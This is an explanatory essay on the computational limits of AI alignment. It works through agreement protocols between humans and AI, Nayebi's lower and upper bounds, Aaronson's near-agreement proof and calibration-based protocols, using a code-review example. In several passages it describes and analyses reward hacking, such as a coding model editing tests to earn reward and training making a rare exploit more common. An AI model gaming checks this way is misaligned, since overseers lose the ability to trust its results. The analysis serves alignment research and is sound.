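# Useful AI alignment when full alignment is computationally hard: approximation, restricted targets and tractable cases

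## What makes alignment computationally hard

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to act in accordance with human values and intentions. Most research on it is practical, with developers training a model, looking for bad behaviour and training again. A smaller group of researchers uses theoretical computer science and game theory to study how many messages, how much computing time or how many human judgments any method would need before an AI system and the people it serves agreed closely enough to count as aligned. Some of their results put full alignment out of reach even for perfectly rational participants with unlimited computing power. But each result holds under stated conditions, and useful alignment may still be possible where those conditions aren't met.

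The standard practical alignment method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first train a language model on good answers written by people. Human raters then compare pairs of the model's answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a rater would prefer. Finally, an optimisation algorithm adjusts the language model until its answers score highly on the reward model. Because the reward model stands in for human judgment on answers that no rater sees, training can favour answers that score well for the wrong reason. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model scores highly on the measured objective but fails on the intended one. For example, a coding model rewarded for passing tests can earn that reward by editing the tests.

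### Three kinds of barrier

Alignment is sometimes hard because there is too much to communicate. Suppose a company describes every request to its AI assistant by 50 yes-or-no features, such as whether it involves money or a child, and the right response to each combination of features is unrelated to the right response to any other. There are 2^50 combinations, about a quadrillion, and somebody has to supply the answer for each one. A smarter assistant would need just as many answers, because no answer contains any information about the others.

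Computation can be the bottleneck even when all the relevant information has been communicated. An auditor with a neural network's complete weights has all the information needed to determine whether any input makes it produce a forbidden output, but no known method does this quickly for every network. Reasoning from evidence has the same problem. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), notes that basic Bayesian inference over a modest network of linked variables takes exponential time in general.

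And for some questions there is no algorithm. Imagine a tool that reads any program and reports, always correctly, whether the program will ever delete a certain file. Take a program that never touches the file and add a delete command at the very end. The new program deletes the file exactly when the original one finishes running, so the tool would also tell us whether an arbitrary program ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that. Faster hardware is no help here, though limiting the programs or the running time is. (Undecidability results for AI systems use the same trick.)

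### What a worst-case result rules out

Complexity theorists measure the resources needed to solve a problem, such as steps, as a function of the problem's size n, usually for the worst input of each size. An upper bound is a number of steps that a particular algorithm never exceeds. A lower bound applies to every method in some class, and means that each one needs at least that many steps on some input. Up to a constant factor, O(n²) means "at most n²" and Ω(n²) means "at least n²". A problem counts as tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows polynomially, like n² or n³, rather than exponentially, like 2^n. For n = 100, n² is 10,000 and 2^n is about 10^30.

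The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. NP contains those for which it can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, illustrate the difference with Sudoku, where filling in the grid can be painstaking but checking a finished one takes seconds. In the blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow imagines a request to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Checking a list of 300 names means looking up 44,850 pairs, which a computer can do quickly, but nobody knows how to find such a group significantly faster than by trying all the possibilities.

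A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would yield a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. PSPACE contains NP and consists of the problems a computer can solve with polynomial memory and no time limit. A typical example is deciding whether the first player in a board game of limited length can force a win. The player needs a move such that, for every reply, there is a further move, and so on until the game is won. A "yes" answer has no obvious short certificate that anyone could check.

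None of this makes every instance hard. 3-SAT, which asks for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions involving three variables each, is NP-hard, but it becomes easy if each condition involves only two variables. Even without that restriction, engineers routinely run SAT solvers on large practical formulas, and Fortnow notes in the same Computational Complexity post that P ≠ NP is compatible with solvers and neural networks that handle the problems people care about.

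Accepting an approximate answer can also help. The Max Cut problem is to divide a network into two groups so that as many linked pairs as possible are separated. Finding the best division is NP-hard, but a fast algorithm guarantees about 88% of the optimum. Whether a fast algorithm could do better was open for decades. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, and as Aaronson explained in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the conjecture implies that for a range of optimisation problems even a slight improvement on the standard approximation technique is NP-hard. Approximation therefore makes some problems tractable, but for others it works only up to a definite threshold.

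### Aumann's theorem and the common prior

The alignment results that matter most here grew out of a theorem in Robert Aumann's 1976 paper *Agreeing to Disagree*. The paper considers two people who reason perfectly, start from the same probabilities and then receive different private evidence. Their resulting probabilities for an event must be equal if those probabilities are common knowledge, meaning that each person knows the other's probability, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end.

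Reaching agreement depends heavily on a shared starting point, or common prior. Suppose an engineer, Alice, starts out 90% confident that a contractor's code is safe, while an AI coding assistant starts at 60%, and neither has looked at the code. If they tell each other their numbers, neither learns anything, because the numbers reflect no evidence. They could repeat this forever and stay 30 points apart. A common prior is an awkward assumption for alignment, because a human and a machine learning system have no particular reason to begin with the same beliefs.

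The theorem also puts no limit on how long a conversation must run before it reaches agreement. Scott Aaronson studied that length in 2005. He required only agreement to within some tolerance and with high probability, but he still assumed a common prior.

### Agreement between a human and an AI

In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2026) drops the common prior and extends the set-up to many objectives and many participants. He calls the result ⟨M,N,ε,δ⟩-agreement, in which N agents, human and AI, must agree on M objectives to within a tolerance ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The smallest interesting case has one objective and two agents, such as Alice and the assistant judging whether a proposed code change is safe to merge.

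The change may contain an ordinary bug, a security hole, both or neither, so the state space has size D = 4. The objective f scores each state between 0 and 1. In this example, a clean change scores 1, a change with only an ordinary bug scores 0.5, and any change with a security hole scores 0. Both agents use the same f and are unsure only about which state they are in. A dispute over what "safe" means would have to be modeled as a second objective or as part of the state.

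Each agent has a prior over the states. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose they share a prior of 60% clean, 20% bug only, 10% hole only and 10% both. Each also has private knowledge, which the framework represents as a partition of the states into groups. The agent knows which group contains the true state but can't tell apart the states within that group. Alice has audited the change for security, so she knows whether there is a hole but not whether there is a bug. The assistant has run the tests, so it knows whether there is a bug but not whether there is a hole. Each knows what the other checked for, but not what the other found.

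Now suppose the change contains a bug but no hole. Alice can rule out the two states with a hole, so her expected value for f is (0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5) / 0.8, or 0.875. The assistant can rule out the two bug-free states, so its expected value is (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0) / 0.3, or about 0.33. Alice sends her number. She would have sent 0 if she had found a hole, so the assistant infers that there is none and raises its estimate to 0.5, which it sends back. It would have sent 1 if it had found no bug, so Alice infers that there is one, and both estimates are 0.5 after two messages.

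In general the agents exchange messages for T rounds, each message narrowing what its recipients consider possible. They have reached agreement if, for every pair of agents i and k and every objective j,

Pr( | E_i[f_j] − E_k[f_j] | ≤ ε_j ) > 1 − δ_j,

where E_i[f_j] is agent i's expected value for objective j given everything it knows after round T. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, Alice's estimate and the assistant's would have to lie within 0.05 of each other with probability above 99%. Setting both parameters to zero gives exact agreement.

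When the agents' priors differ, Nayebi measures the gap by the prior distance ν, the smallest total change in beliefs that would give them a common prior. If each agent has a single prior, ν is the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. For the contractor's code, ν is |0.9 − 0.6| + |0.1 − 0.4| = 0.6. In his algorithm, the agents use their first messages to reach a common prior, and only then start an exchange like the one between Alice and the assistant.

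The criterion requires only agreement, which is weaker than being right. If Alice and the assistant share a mistaken prior, they can converge on the same wrong number. Nayebi also assumes that nobody misreports for strategic reasons. He makes the task easier in both ways on purpose, because he wants to prove lower bounds that hold even in the best case.

He maps the framework onto RLHF and its relatives as follows.

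| Part of the model | Code review | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives (M) | Is the change safe? | Helpfulness, harmlessness, honesty, refusal, privacy |
| Agents (N) | Alice and the assistant | Human raters and AI systems |
| States (D) | Clean, bug, hole, both | Prompts and the model's responses, including its use of tools |
| Messages | Expected safety scores | Pairwise preferences, ratings, safety flags |
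| End point | Estimates within ε | A reward model consistent with the raters' judgments |

Ordinary RLHF fits the framework loosely in places. Raters send judgments one way and seldom revise them after hearing from the model, so there is less back-and-forth than the framework allows. Nayebi answers that noise, limited reasoning and strategic behaviour can only make matters harder than they are for ideal agents. That seems right for any fixed set of objectives and priors. But his lower bounds, which grow with the number of objectives and agents, show only that there are some objectives and priors for which no protocol can do better than the bound. He chose difficult ones for the proof, and it doesn't show whether the things people want from AI systems are anything like as difficult.

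### Which barriers depend on conjectures

Communication bounds, like undecidability results, need no unproven assumption. The communication bounds come from counting. A conversation of b bits can go in at most 2^b different ways. If the parties have to distinguish more outcomes than that, two outcomes will produce the same conversation, and the parties will get one of them wrong. Conveying one number to two decimal places takes about 7 bits, and conveying M unrelated numbers takes M times as many. Nayebi's *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (2025), an earlier version of the agreement paper, uses this kind of counting to prove his general lower bound. The bound holds even for agents with unlimited computing power, so no future algorithm can get around it. His stronger bounds are also unconditional, but they cover narrower classes of protocol, such as those in which each message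 bit can shift the odds only by a limited factor.

A problem can be proved NP-hard, but this rules out a fast algorithm only if P ≠ NP, which remains unproved as of early December 2026. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP. Aaronson put his confidence at 96% in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), after an algebraic analogue of the conjecture was proved in November.

Many published hardness results assume more than P ≠ NP. They depend on a conjecture about exactly how fast the best algorithm can be. Several of these conjectures turned out to be false in autumn 2026. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted two of the best known, using an algorithm that Anthropic's model Claude discovered. The 3SUM hypothesis held that deciding whether three of n numbers add up to zero takes about n² steps, and the all-pairs shortest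 paths hypothesis held that computing the distance between every two points of a network takes about n³. The exponents are now 1.9992 and 2.9995. For a billion numbers, the new 3SUM exponent would save under 2% of the steps, ignoring constant factors, which could easily cancel the gain.

Later in October OpenAI, followed by Anthropic, refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT on n variables takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c > 0. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the exponent in OpenAI's new running time as roughly n log log n / √(log n), which grows only slightly more slowly than n. The refutation changes nothing in practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the paper's parameters that the algorithm is still an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables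 and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Fortnow concludes in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the standard method behind today's SAT solvers.

How far we can trust a hardness result in alignment depends largely on which assumption its proof uses. Finding a large group of mutual friends is still NP-hard, but the stronger claim that it takes 2^Ω(n) time on a network of n people relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis and now needs another argument.

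## How the cost of agreement grows with values, people and situations

Nayebi proves four lower bounds and several upper bounds on the cost of ⟨M,N,ε,δ⟩-agreement. Only one lower bound holds for every protocol, and it depends on the number of objectives and agents but not on the number of states. The number of states starts to affect the cost when the agents begin with different beliefs or have limited computing power. It can then easily become the largest factor, because it doubles with every yes-or-no feature that can affect the right answer.

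### The minimum for any protocol

By Proposition 1, there are objectives, state spaces and priors for which every protocol has to exchange at least

Ω(MN² log(1/ε)) bits.

The full proof, in an earlier version of Nayebi's paper, uses a very simple objective. Suppose Alice and the AI assistant each receive a random number between 0 and 1, and the objective is the average of the two. Alice gets 0.9 and the assistant gets 0.2. Neither knows the other's number, so each assumes it is 0.5, which makes Alice's estimate 0.70 and the assistant's 0.35. Because the numbers are independent, Alice and the assistant can close the gap only by communicating them. To agree reliably to within ε, they must narrow each number to a range about ε wide, which takes about log₂(1/ε) bits, and M times as many for M unrelated objectives.

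Alice and the assistant share a prior throughout this example. Giving people and AI systems identical starting beliefs would therefore not lower the minimum.

The N² factor comes from adding up the communication needed by every pair of agents, and it seems less solid than the rest. The sum treats each pair's conversation as separate, but agents in the framework broadcast their messages to everyone. If ten agents each held one number and the objective was the average of all ten, each could announce its number once, and the total communication would grow in proportion to N. Quadratic growth looks right for private two-way conversations but too high for a group whose members can all hear each other. It also assumes that every pair has to agree. If the AI systems only had to agree with Alice, there would be N − 1 pairs.

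The bound in Proposition 1 is linear in the number of objectives, M, so it is prohibitive only when M is enormous. At ε = 0.01, log₂(1/ε) is about 6.6, so two agents need about 27 bits per objective, ignoring constants. A thousand objectives would take 27,000 bits, or about 3 kilobytes, and a million would take about 3 megabytes, roughly the size of one phone photo. Nayebi has in mind a separate objective for every state. If 50 yes-or-no features describe each state, that would mean 2^50 objectives and about 3 × 10^16 bits, or nearly 4 million gigabytes.

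Nayebi calls this a "no free lunch" principle and concludes that encoding "all human values" is intractable. But the proposition takes M as given, and the proof doesn't show that human values are that numerous. A list of a million separate values would be hard to write but easy to send. Encoding values is intractable only if they have to be specified separately for each situation, like the right responses in the 50-feature example, and human values don't seem to work like that. A child picks up the values of the people around it in about 20 years, or 600 million seconds, far too short for a separate lesson on each of 10^15 situations. Even allowing for what children inherit, human values must have a lot more structure than the worst case.

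Another objection is that language models may already get most of the bits from pretraining, when they learn to predict text. Thirty trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) amount to roughly 10^15 bits. If that text contains nearly everything there is to know about human values, developers only have to point the model to the right part of what it has already learned. Nayebi has replied that the model still needs the bits and just gets them earlier. A short pointer works only because the model has already learned to tell the possibilities apart during pretraining, and the lower bound applies at whatever stage the model gets the bits.

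He is right about the total, but the objection is about how hard each bit is to obtain. A bit of existing text is far easier to obtain than a bit of a human rater's judgment. And in the example behind Proposition 1, neither agent knows anything about the other's number, whereas a model has been trained on a great deal of text about what people want. Picking one out of a billion candidate value systems takes only 30 bits. It is still hard to find out whether the model interprets those bits as its developers meant them, and counting bits doesn't help with that.

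### When starting beliefs differ

Proposition 2 covers "smooth" protocols, in which the agents' beliefs are no further apart at the end than at the start. The lower bound becomes Ω(MN²(ν + log(1/ε))), where ν is the prior distance. The bound barely changes, because ν is at most 1 here and so adds at most one bit per objective and pair of agents.

Proposition 3 makes a large difference, because it multiplies ν by the number of states:

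Ω(MN²(Dν + log(1/ε))) bits.

It applies to a narrower class of protocols, in which each bit of a message can change the relative likelihood of any two states by at most a constant factor β. The agents' initial knowledge has to connect all the states in a single network with no redundant links. The agents also have to reach a common prior by satisfying a set of equations between their beliefs that the game theorists Ziv Hellman and Dov Samet worked out in 2012. Roughly, the agents need to make their relative odds agree across D states, and because each bit can shift the odds by at most a factor β, the number of bits has to grow with how many of the odds differ and by how much.

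If ν = 0.6, the distance between Alice and the assistant over the contractor's code, and the state space has 2^20 (about a million) states, two agents need about 2.5 million bits per objective. At ε = 0.1, Proposition 1 alone would require 13 bits.

Nayebi considers the limit on each bit realistic because people and machines usually revise their beliefs in small steps. That seems fair for noisy ratings of a model's answers, but many useful messages cause larger changes. In the code-review example, the assistant learned from Alice's first number that there was no security hole, which ruled out two of the four states at once. No finite β allows that, so Proposition 3 doesn't cover even this ordinary conversation. Teams that can exchange decisive evidence, such as a failing test or a working exploit, may need far fewer bits.

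### An algorithm that always reaches agreement

The lower bounds would be uninteresting if agreement were impossible anyway. Theorem 1 rules this out with an explicit algorithm. N rational agents with unlimited computing power reach ⟨M,N,ε,δ⟩-agreement, with a total failure probability of at most δ across all M objectives, after

O(MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²)) messages.

The two terms correspond to two phases of the conversation. In the first phase, the agents send each other their current estimates along a network that connects them all. As long as they disagree, some agent receives an estimate it didn't expect within O(N) messages and can rule out at least one state. An agent that begins with D possible states can do this at most D − 1 times before only one state is left. With N agents, this happens fewer than ND times, with O(N) messages each time, so after O(N²D) messages their beliefs are compatible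 with a common prior.

In the second phase, as Aaronson had shown, each agent's estimate behaves like a random walk between 0 and 1, with steps of about ε while the disagreement lasts. An unbiased walk with steps of that size soon reaches 0 or 1, which limits how long the disagreement can last. Aaronson's bound for N agents grows as N³/(ε²δ²) when messages travel around a ring. Every pair has to agree, so Nayebi divides the allowed failure probability δ by N², which multiplies the bound by N⁴ and makes it grow as N⁷. Dividing the failure probability among M objectives adds a factor of M², and handling the objectives one at a time adds another factor of M.

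Here are the two terms for ε = δ = 0.1, ignoring constants:

| Case | First term, MN²D | Second term, M³N⁷/(ε²δ²) |
|---|---|---|
| M = 1, N = 2, D = 2^20 | 4.2 million | 1.28 million |
| M = 1, N = 2, D = 2^40 | 4.4 trillion | 1.28 million |
| M = 30, N = 2, D = 2^20 | 126 million | 34.6 billion |
| M = 30, N = 2, D = 2^40 | 132 trillion | 34.6 billion |
| M = 1, N = 10, D = 2^20 | 105 million | 100 billion |

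Going from 20 yes-or-no features to 40 multiplies the first term by a million and doesn't change the second. Going from one objective to 30 multiplies the first term by 30 and the second by 27,000. With 30 objectives, the number of objectives is the main problem if there are 20 features, but the number of states is still the main problem if there are 40. Computers could exchange 4.2 million messages quickly, but if Alice had to supply half of them at ten seconds each, she would need eight months without a break.

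Some of these figures come from pessimistic choices in the proof. The factor of 27,000 for M = 30 comes mostly from requiring all 30 objectives to succeed together with 90% probability. If each objective could separately have a 10% chance of failure, the second term would be 38.4 million. The N⁷ comes from assuming that the agents pass messages around a ring. It falls to N⁵ if they all communicate through a central hub, because no message then travels more than two steps.

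Theorem 1 bounds the number of messages, but each message is a real number that could require infinitely many bits. In Proposition 4, the agents instead report only whether their estimate is high, medium or low relative to set thresholds. Each report takes two bits, and the bound on the number of messages stays the same. For the protocols in Proposition 3, this brings the upper and lower bounds close together. Both then contain MN²D, but the lower bound also has the factor ν, so the gap between them widens when the priors are nearly the same.

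For protocols in general, the gap between the bounds is still huge. In the table's first case, the minimum is 13 bits and the guarantee is about 5.5 million messages, and where a real conversation would fall is unknown. In the code-review example, D was 4, which makes the two terms 16 and 1.28 million, but Alice and the assistant agreed exactly after two messages. Nayebi suggests that his bounds could inform governance thresholds, but with unknown constants and such wide gaps, they are more useful for choosing which quantity to reduce than for setting a threshold.

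### Agents with limited computing power

So far the agents have been able to work out instantly what any message implies. In Theorem 2 they can only score a given state and draw random samples from one another's beliefs. Their messages also contain a little random noise. Nayebi found that uniform noise isn't enough for his convergence proof. He counts human and AI time separately, because asking a person usually takes much longer.

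Under these conditions, interpreting a message takes a lot of computation. To understand Alice's third message, the assistant has to sample many situations she might be in and estimate what she would have said in each. But what she would have said depends on how she understood the assistant's second message, so each sampled situation needs its own batch of samples, and so on back to the first message. With B samples at each level, a conversation of t messages takes about B^t samples. The theorem requires B to be at least 40/ε, which is 400 for ε = 0.1, so ten messages would take about 10^26 samples.

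The running time in Theorem 2 is what one gets by putting the message counts from Theorem 1 into the exponent. Leaving out logarithmic factors there, it is

O(M · T · (B^(N²D) + B^(9M²N⁷/(ε²δ²)))),

where T is the time in which every agent draws one sample and scores one state, and δ is the part of the failure probability reserved for the second phase. This is exponential in the number of states, which is itself exponential in the number of features.

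Corollary 1 covers a stricter case, in which an outside observer could hardly tell the agents' conversation apart from one between perfect reasoners. The parameter ρ limits how well the observer can do. Nayebi calls such agents "total Bayesian wannabes", extending a term of the economist Robin Hanson's. He calculates that two of them with a common prior, one objective and the very lenient values ε = δ = ρ = 1/2 would use about 10^(10^13.28) calls to the sampling and scoring routines to reach agreement. That number has about 19 trillion digits, compared with 80 for the number of atoms in the observable universe.

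This number is an upper bound for one protocol under an unusually demanding requirement, and Nayebi doesn't prove that other methods need anything close to it. With the same ε and δ and a common prior, agents with unlimited computing power need at most about 2,048 messages, again ignoring constants. The code-review example also had two agents, one objective and a common prior, yet it took only a few lines of arithmetic. Imitating a perfect reasoner by brute-force sampling is hopeless, but agreement may still be feasible by other methods.

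### Rare events and reward hacking

Proposition 5 is a true lower bound for agents with limited computing power, though only for sampling-tree protocols, meaning those that interpret messages by nested sampling as above. For any such protocol there are a task and two agents, with priors at least ν apart, for which the protocol must draw Ω(1/ν) samples before it sends its first message. The reason is simple. If Alice gives a one-in-a-million chance to an event that the assistant considers impossible, the assistant will need around a million samples from her beliefs before it is likely to come across the difference. Nayebi then makes the event extremely rare, with a probability of about e^(−D), and the cost becomes

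Ω(M · T · e^D),

where T now includes only the time for sampling.

That is very rare. Among 100 states the average probability is 1%, while e^(−100) is about 4 × 10^(−44). Objectives in the framework are scores between 0 and 1, so missing an event this improbable barely changes an expected score, and two agents who both overlooked it could still agree to within ε with probability above 1 − δ. The exponential growth seems to come from requiring the protocol to detect the difference in priors, which the agreement criterion does not require. A rare catastrophe may still matter a great deal to people, but then the objective has to reflect that, for example by scoring only the dangerous situations. Nayebi notes that the framework can model rare events.

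Nayebi concludes from Propositions 3 and 5 that reward hacking is "globally inevitable" in large state spaces. He repeated the claim in a June 2026 talk, adding that there are "no globally unhackable reward functions". The propositions don't quite establish this. Like the other lower bounds, they apply only to the hardest objectives. For example, if the only requirement is that an assistant never transfers money without approval, two yes-or-no features settle every case, however many other features a request has. The bound in Proposition 3 is also finite. By Theorem 1, agents with unlimited computing power will reach agreement if they can keep talking for long enough. The most one could call inevitable is therefore some remaining disagreement when resources are too limited.

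Disagreement leads to reward hacking only if the AI system finds a state where the measured reward is wrong and exploits the error. Neither proposition covers this step, but training often makes it happen. A coding model might at first edit the tests in only one attempt in a million, too rarely for any rater to notice. If that attempt earns a high reward, training makes the behaviour more common, so its initial rarity offers little protection. Raters who keep sampling during training also get more chances to see the behaviour as it becomes more common, provided they recognise it.

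The defensible claim is that no fixed number of samples can rule out reward hacking for every possible objective in a large state space. This is weaker than saying that reward hacking is inevitable, but both claims support concentrating oversight on the situations where failure would do the most harm.

### Which quantity each pathway changes

In the same talk, Nayebi sorted the remedies by the barrier they address. For large M and N, he recommends "compressing" the objectives, either to a short list for each use, such as coding, or to a few values that almost everyone accepts. For large D, he recommends compressing the state space. Reducing the number of objectives doesn't change N, but the total still falls because every bound multiplies M by N. The table extends this to the other pathways.

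| Pathway | Quantity changed | Effect on the bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting approximate agreement | ε and δ go up | Doubling both divides the second term of Theorem 1 by 16 and leaves the first alone |
| Starting from similar beliefs | ν goes down | At ν = 0 the Dν term in Proposition 3 disappears, and agents who know their common prior can skip the first phase of Theorem 1 |
| Simple structure in beliefs and goals | D goes down, sometimes ν | Every yes-or-no feature that the objective can ignore halves D |
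| Fewer values | M goes down | Going from 30 objectives to 5 divides the second term of Theorem 1 by 216 |
| Corrigibility | M goes down | A small, fixed set of objectives replaces an open-ended list |
| Rules and shortcuts | D goes down | A rule that considers fewer features has fewer states to tell apart, and scoring each one takes less time |
| Testing the most dangerous situations | D goes down | Only the selected states count, with no guarantee for the others |
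| Verifying restricted cases | D goes down | Limits on programs or running time keep the number of states manageable |
| Debate | None directly | The aim is to need fewer human judgments, which are usually the slowest part of T |
| Several imperfect models | N goes up | Costs rise unless the method drops the demand that every pair agree |

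## Agreeing within a tolerance instead of exactly

Exact agreement can force two people to tell each other everything they know. If each holds n bits of relevant knowledge, Aaronson shows in *The Complexity of Agreement* that they may need to exchange 2n bits in the worst case. He also proves that near-agreement is fast. Two agents with a common prior will have estimates within ε of each other, with probability at least 1 − δ, after at most 1/(δε²) messages. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is 2,000 messages, whether the world has four possible states or 2^1000. Aaronson had expected near-agreement to be slow as well, which would have explained why honest people go on disagreeing.

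### Why disagreement runs out

The proof uses a quantity that rises with every substantial disagreement but can't rise forever. Suppose Alice and the AI assistant share a prior and take turns announcing their estimates. Alice announces p, and the assistant combines it with its own evidence to get a new estimate q. The new estimate may be higher or lower than p, but its average over everything the assistant might know must equal p. If Alice expected a better-informed estimate to be higher than hers, she should already have raised her own.

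People don't argue the way ideal reasoners with a common prior would. In Aaronson's example, Bob thinks there is a 5% chance that useful quantum computers will arrive by 2050, and Alice tells him she thinks the chance is 90%. If both were ideal reasoners with a common prior, Alice should expect Bob's next estimate to be 90% on average.

Because q averages to p for each value of p, the average of q × p equals the average of p², and therefore

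E[q²] − E[p²] = E[(q − p)²],

where E is the average over the shared prior. If p and q differ by more than ε with probability at least δ, the right-hand side is more than δε². So until the agents reach agreement, every message raises the average squared estimate by more than δε². Estimates lie between 0 and 1, so the average can't exceed 1, and there is room for at most 1/(δε²) such messages.

In the code-review example, Alice's first estimate was 0.875 if she had found no security hole and 0 otherwise, so its average square is 0.8 × 0.875² = 0.6125. Once the assistant hears that number, it knows the true score, which is 1 in 60% of cases and 0.5 in 20%, so its own estimate has an average square of 0.65. The rise of 0.0375 equals the average squared gap between Alice's estimate and the assistant's. No estimate can have a higher average square than the true score, so the two agree once Alice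 has heard the reply.

This argument doesn't depend on the number of states. The agents only have to end up with the same estimate of the function, and they can do that while both still know little about its actual value. Computing a random function of two n-bit inputs, by contrast, takes about n bits of communication, even to within 0.1.

Aaronson also showed that announcing one's estimate isn't always the best method. He constructed a case in which each announcement settles one disagreement and opens another, so agents who exchange estimates need nearly 1/ε² messages. In the same case, two short messages are enough if the agents instead send a list of their private bits, with each bit made a little noisier than the one before.

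### What tolerance does not buy

The reduction in communication depends on δ as much as on ε. Aaronson conjectures that agreeing to within ε in every single state would sometimes take on the order of n bits. The agents need far fewer because they may fail to agree in some states, and the theorem allows those to be the dangerous ones. For an AI agent, the 5% of cases without agreement could include every request to do something irreversible. The 5% is also a probability under the shared prior, so the real failure rate could be much higher if that prior is wrong.

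A tolerance doesn't remove the need for a common prior either. In Nayebi's upper bound, the number of messages agents need to reach a common prior grows with the number of states, however large the tolerance is.

It also doesn't make the reasoning feasible. Aaronson describes how agents with limited computing power could imitate the conversation. The time this takes doesn't depend on n, but it is exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶), which is 8 billion with the values above. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) lists two questions that his result leaves open: when agents can reach agreement with a reasonable amount of computation, and when the estimate they agree on is approximately correct.

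### A track record instead of a shared prior

*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) makes progress on both questions by dropping the common prior and requiring a good track record instead. The protocol runs over a long series of cases, called days. On each day, a human and a model see different information about a case and take turns predicting a number y between 0 and 1. They stop when two successive predictions are within ε of each other, and then both learn y. For Alice and the assistant, y could be 1 if a code change runs for a month without an incident and 0 if it doesn't.

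A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the changes that she rates 70% safe turn out to be safe. Conversation calibration requires this to hold separately for each value of the other party's previous prediction. The model satisfies it if, for every odd round k (the model's turns) and every pair of values v and v′,

Σ 1[model says v in round k] × 1[human said v′ in round k − 1] × (v − y) = 0,

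where the sum covers all days on which the conversation reached round k and 1[…] is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The human has to satisfy the same condition in even rounds. Nobody can meet it exactly, so the formal version sorts the other party's predictions into narrow ranges and allows an error that becomes negligible per day as the days add up.

To see why this leads to agreement, suppose Alice rates 100 changes 40% safe and the assistant replies 70% each time. If the assistant is conversation-calibrated, 70 of them are safe. Alice's total squared error is then 70 × 0.6² + 30 × 0.4² = 30, and the assistant's is 70 × 0.3² + 30 × 0.7² = 21. The difference of 9 equals 100 × (0.7 − 0.4)². So when the two differ by more than ε, the squared error falls by more than ε² per case. If they still disagree on more than a fraction δ of the days, the average over all days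 falls by more than δε² in that round. Since the average can't fall below zero, they agree within 1/(ε²δ) rounds on all but a fraction δ of the days, which matches Aaronson's bound.

In Aaronson's version, the agents only had to agree with each other. Here, each round of disagreement also brings the predictions closer to the outcomes, so over a long series the agreed predictions are on average at least as accurate as either party's first predictions.

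A Bayesian with a correct prior is always conversation-calibrated, whoever they talk to. Conversation calibration is a much weaker condition, because it involves only the last two numbers, while a Bayesian takes the whole conversation into account. This doesn't contradict Nayebi's lower bounds for agents with different priors, because those agents have to agree on a single case without seeing any outcomes. Alice and the assistant can learn from thousands of earlier cases and may fail on some of the later ones.

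### One day of the protocol

The assistant's existing model rates a new change 90% safe. Alice, who knows the release plan, replies 60%. They differ by more than 10 percentage points, so the assistant checks its round 3 records from earlier days when Alice had just said about 60%. About 75% of those changes were safe, so it says 75%. Alice answers 70%, which is close enough to end the conversation. The month passes without an incident, and each adds a safe outcome to the records they used that day.

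Collina and colleagues show how to turn any existing predictive model into a partner of this kind. The wrapper they add to the model keeps a separate record for each round and each range of the human's last prediction, and runs a simple calibration algorithm on each record. For every value on a grid, the algorithm tracks whether past predictions of that value were too high or too low, and it predicts a value next to the point where the errors change sign. Even if an adversary picks the outcomes, the total change needed to make T such predictions perfectly calibrated is at most 2√T + 1. For 10,000 predictions, that is an average of at most about 0.02 each. Nobody has to retrain the model or look inside it, and each message takes very little computation.

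The wrapper takes little computation, partly because it uses the original model only for the opening prediction. From round 3 on, the assistant's number depends on Alice's last number and the records, and no longer on what the assistant sees in the code. In effect, the assistant corrects Alice's estimates for her past errors. A better assistant could keep using its own evidence and still be conversation-calibrated, but the basic guarantee doesn't require this.

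### How many rounds agreement takes

Here are the bounds for ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and d = 10. The last column includes the constants from the formal results for a long but finite series of days.

| What the parties agree on | Bound on rounds | Value | With constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| One number | 1/(ε²δ) | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| d numbers, each to within ε | d/(ε²δ) | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| An action | 1/(εδ) | 200 | 201 |

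Two thousand rounds would mean a thousand replies from Alice about a single code change, which would take nearly three hours at ten seconds per reply. But the proof assumes a starting average squared error of 1, the error of a forecaster who is always certain and always wrong. Someone who always says 50% has an average squared error of 0.25 on yes-or-no questions. With that starting error, the same argument gives about 500 rounds and limits the average conversation to fewer than 30 rounds. If the model is already accurate, the starting error is smaller and these limits are lower still.

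The bound for d numbers compares well with Nayebi's when there are many objectives. For 30 objectives and two agents, with ε = δ = 0.1, the second term of his bound was 34.6 billion messages. If the objectives are treated as 30 numbers to predict, Collina and colleagues' bound is 30,000 rounds, with 30 numbers in each message. They get this bound by adding up the squared errors for all 30 numbers, so progress on any of them counts. However, somebody has to observe all 30 outcomes every day.

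Often Alice and the assistant need to agree only on a decision, not on a probability. In the version for decisions, Alice has a fixed set of actions, such as merge, hold and reject, and a utility function that gives the value of each action for each outcome. Each party sends only the action it thinks is best. They agree when each calculates, from its own forecast, that the other's action has an expected utility within ε of the best action's.

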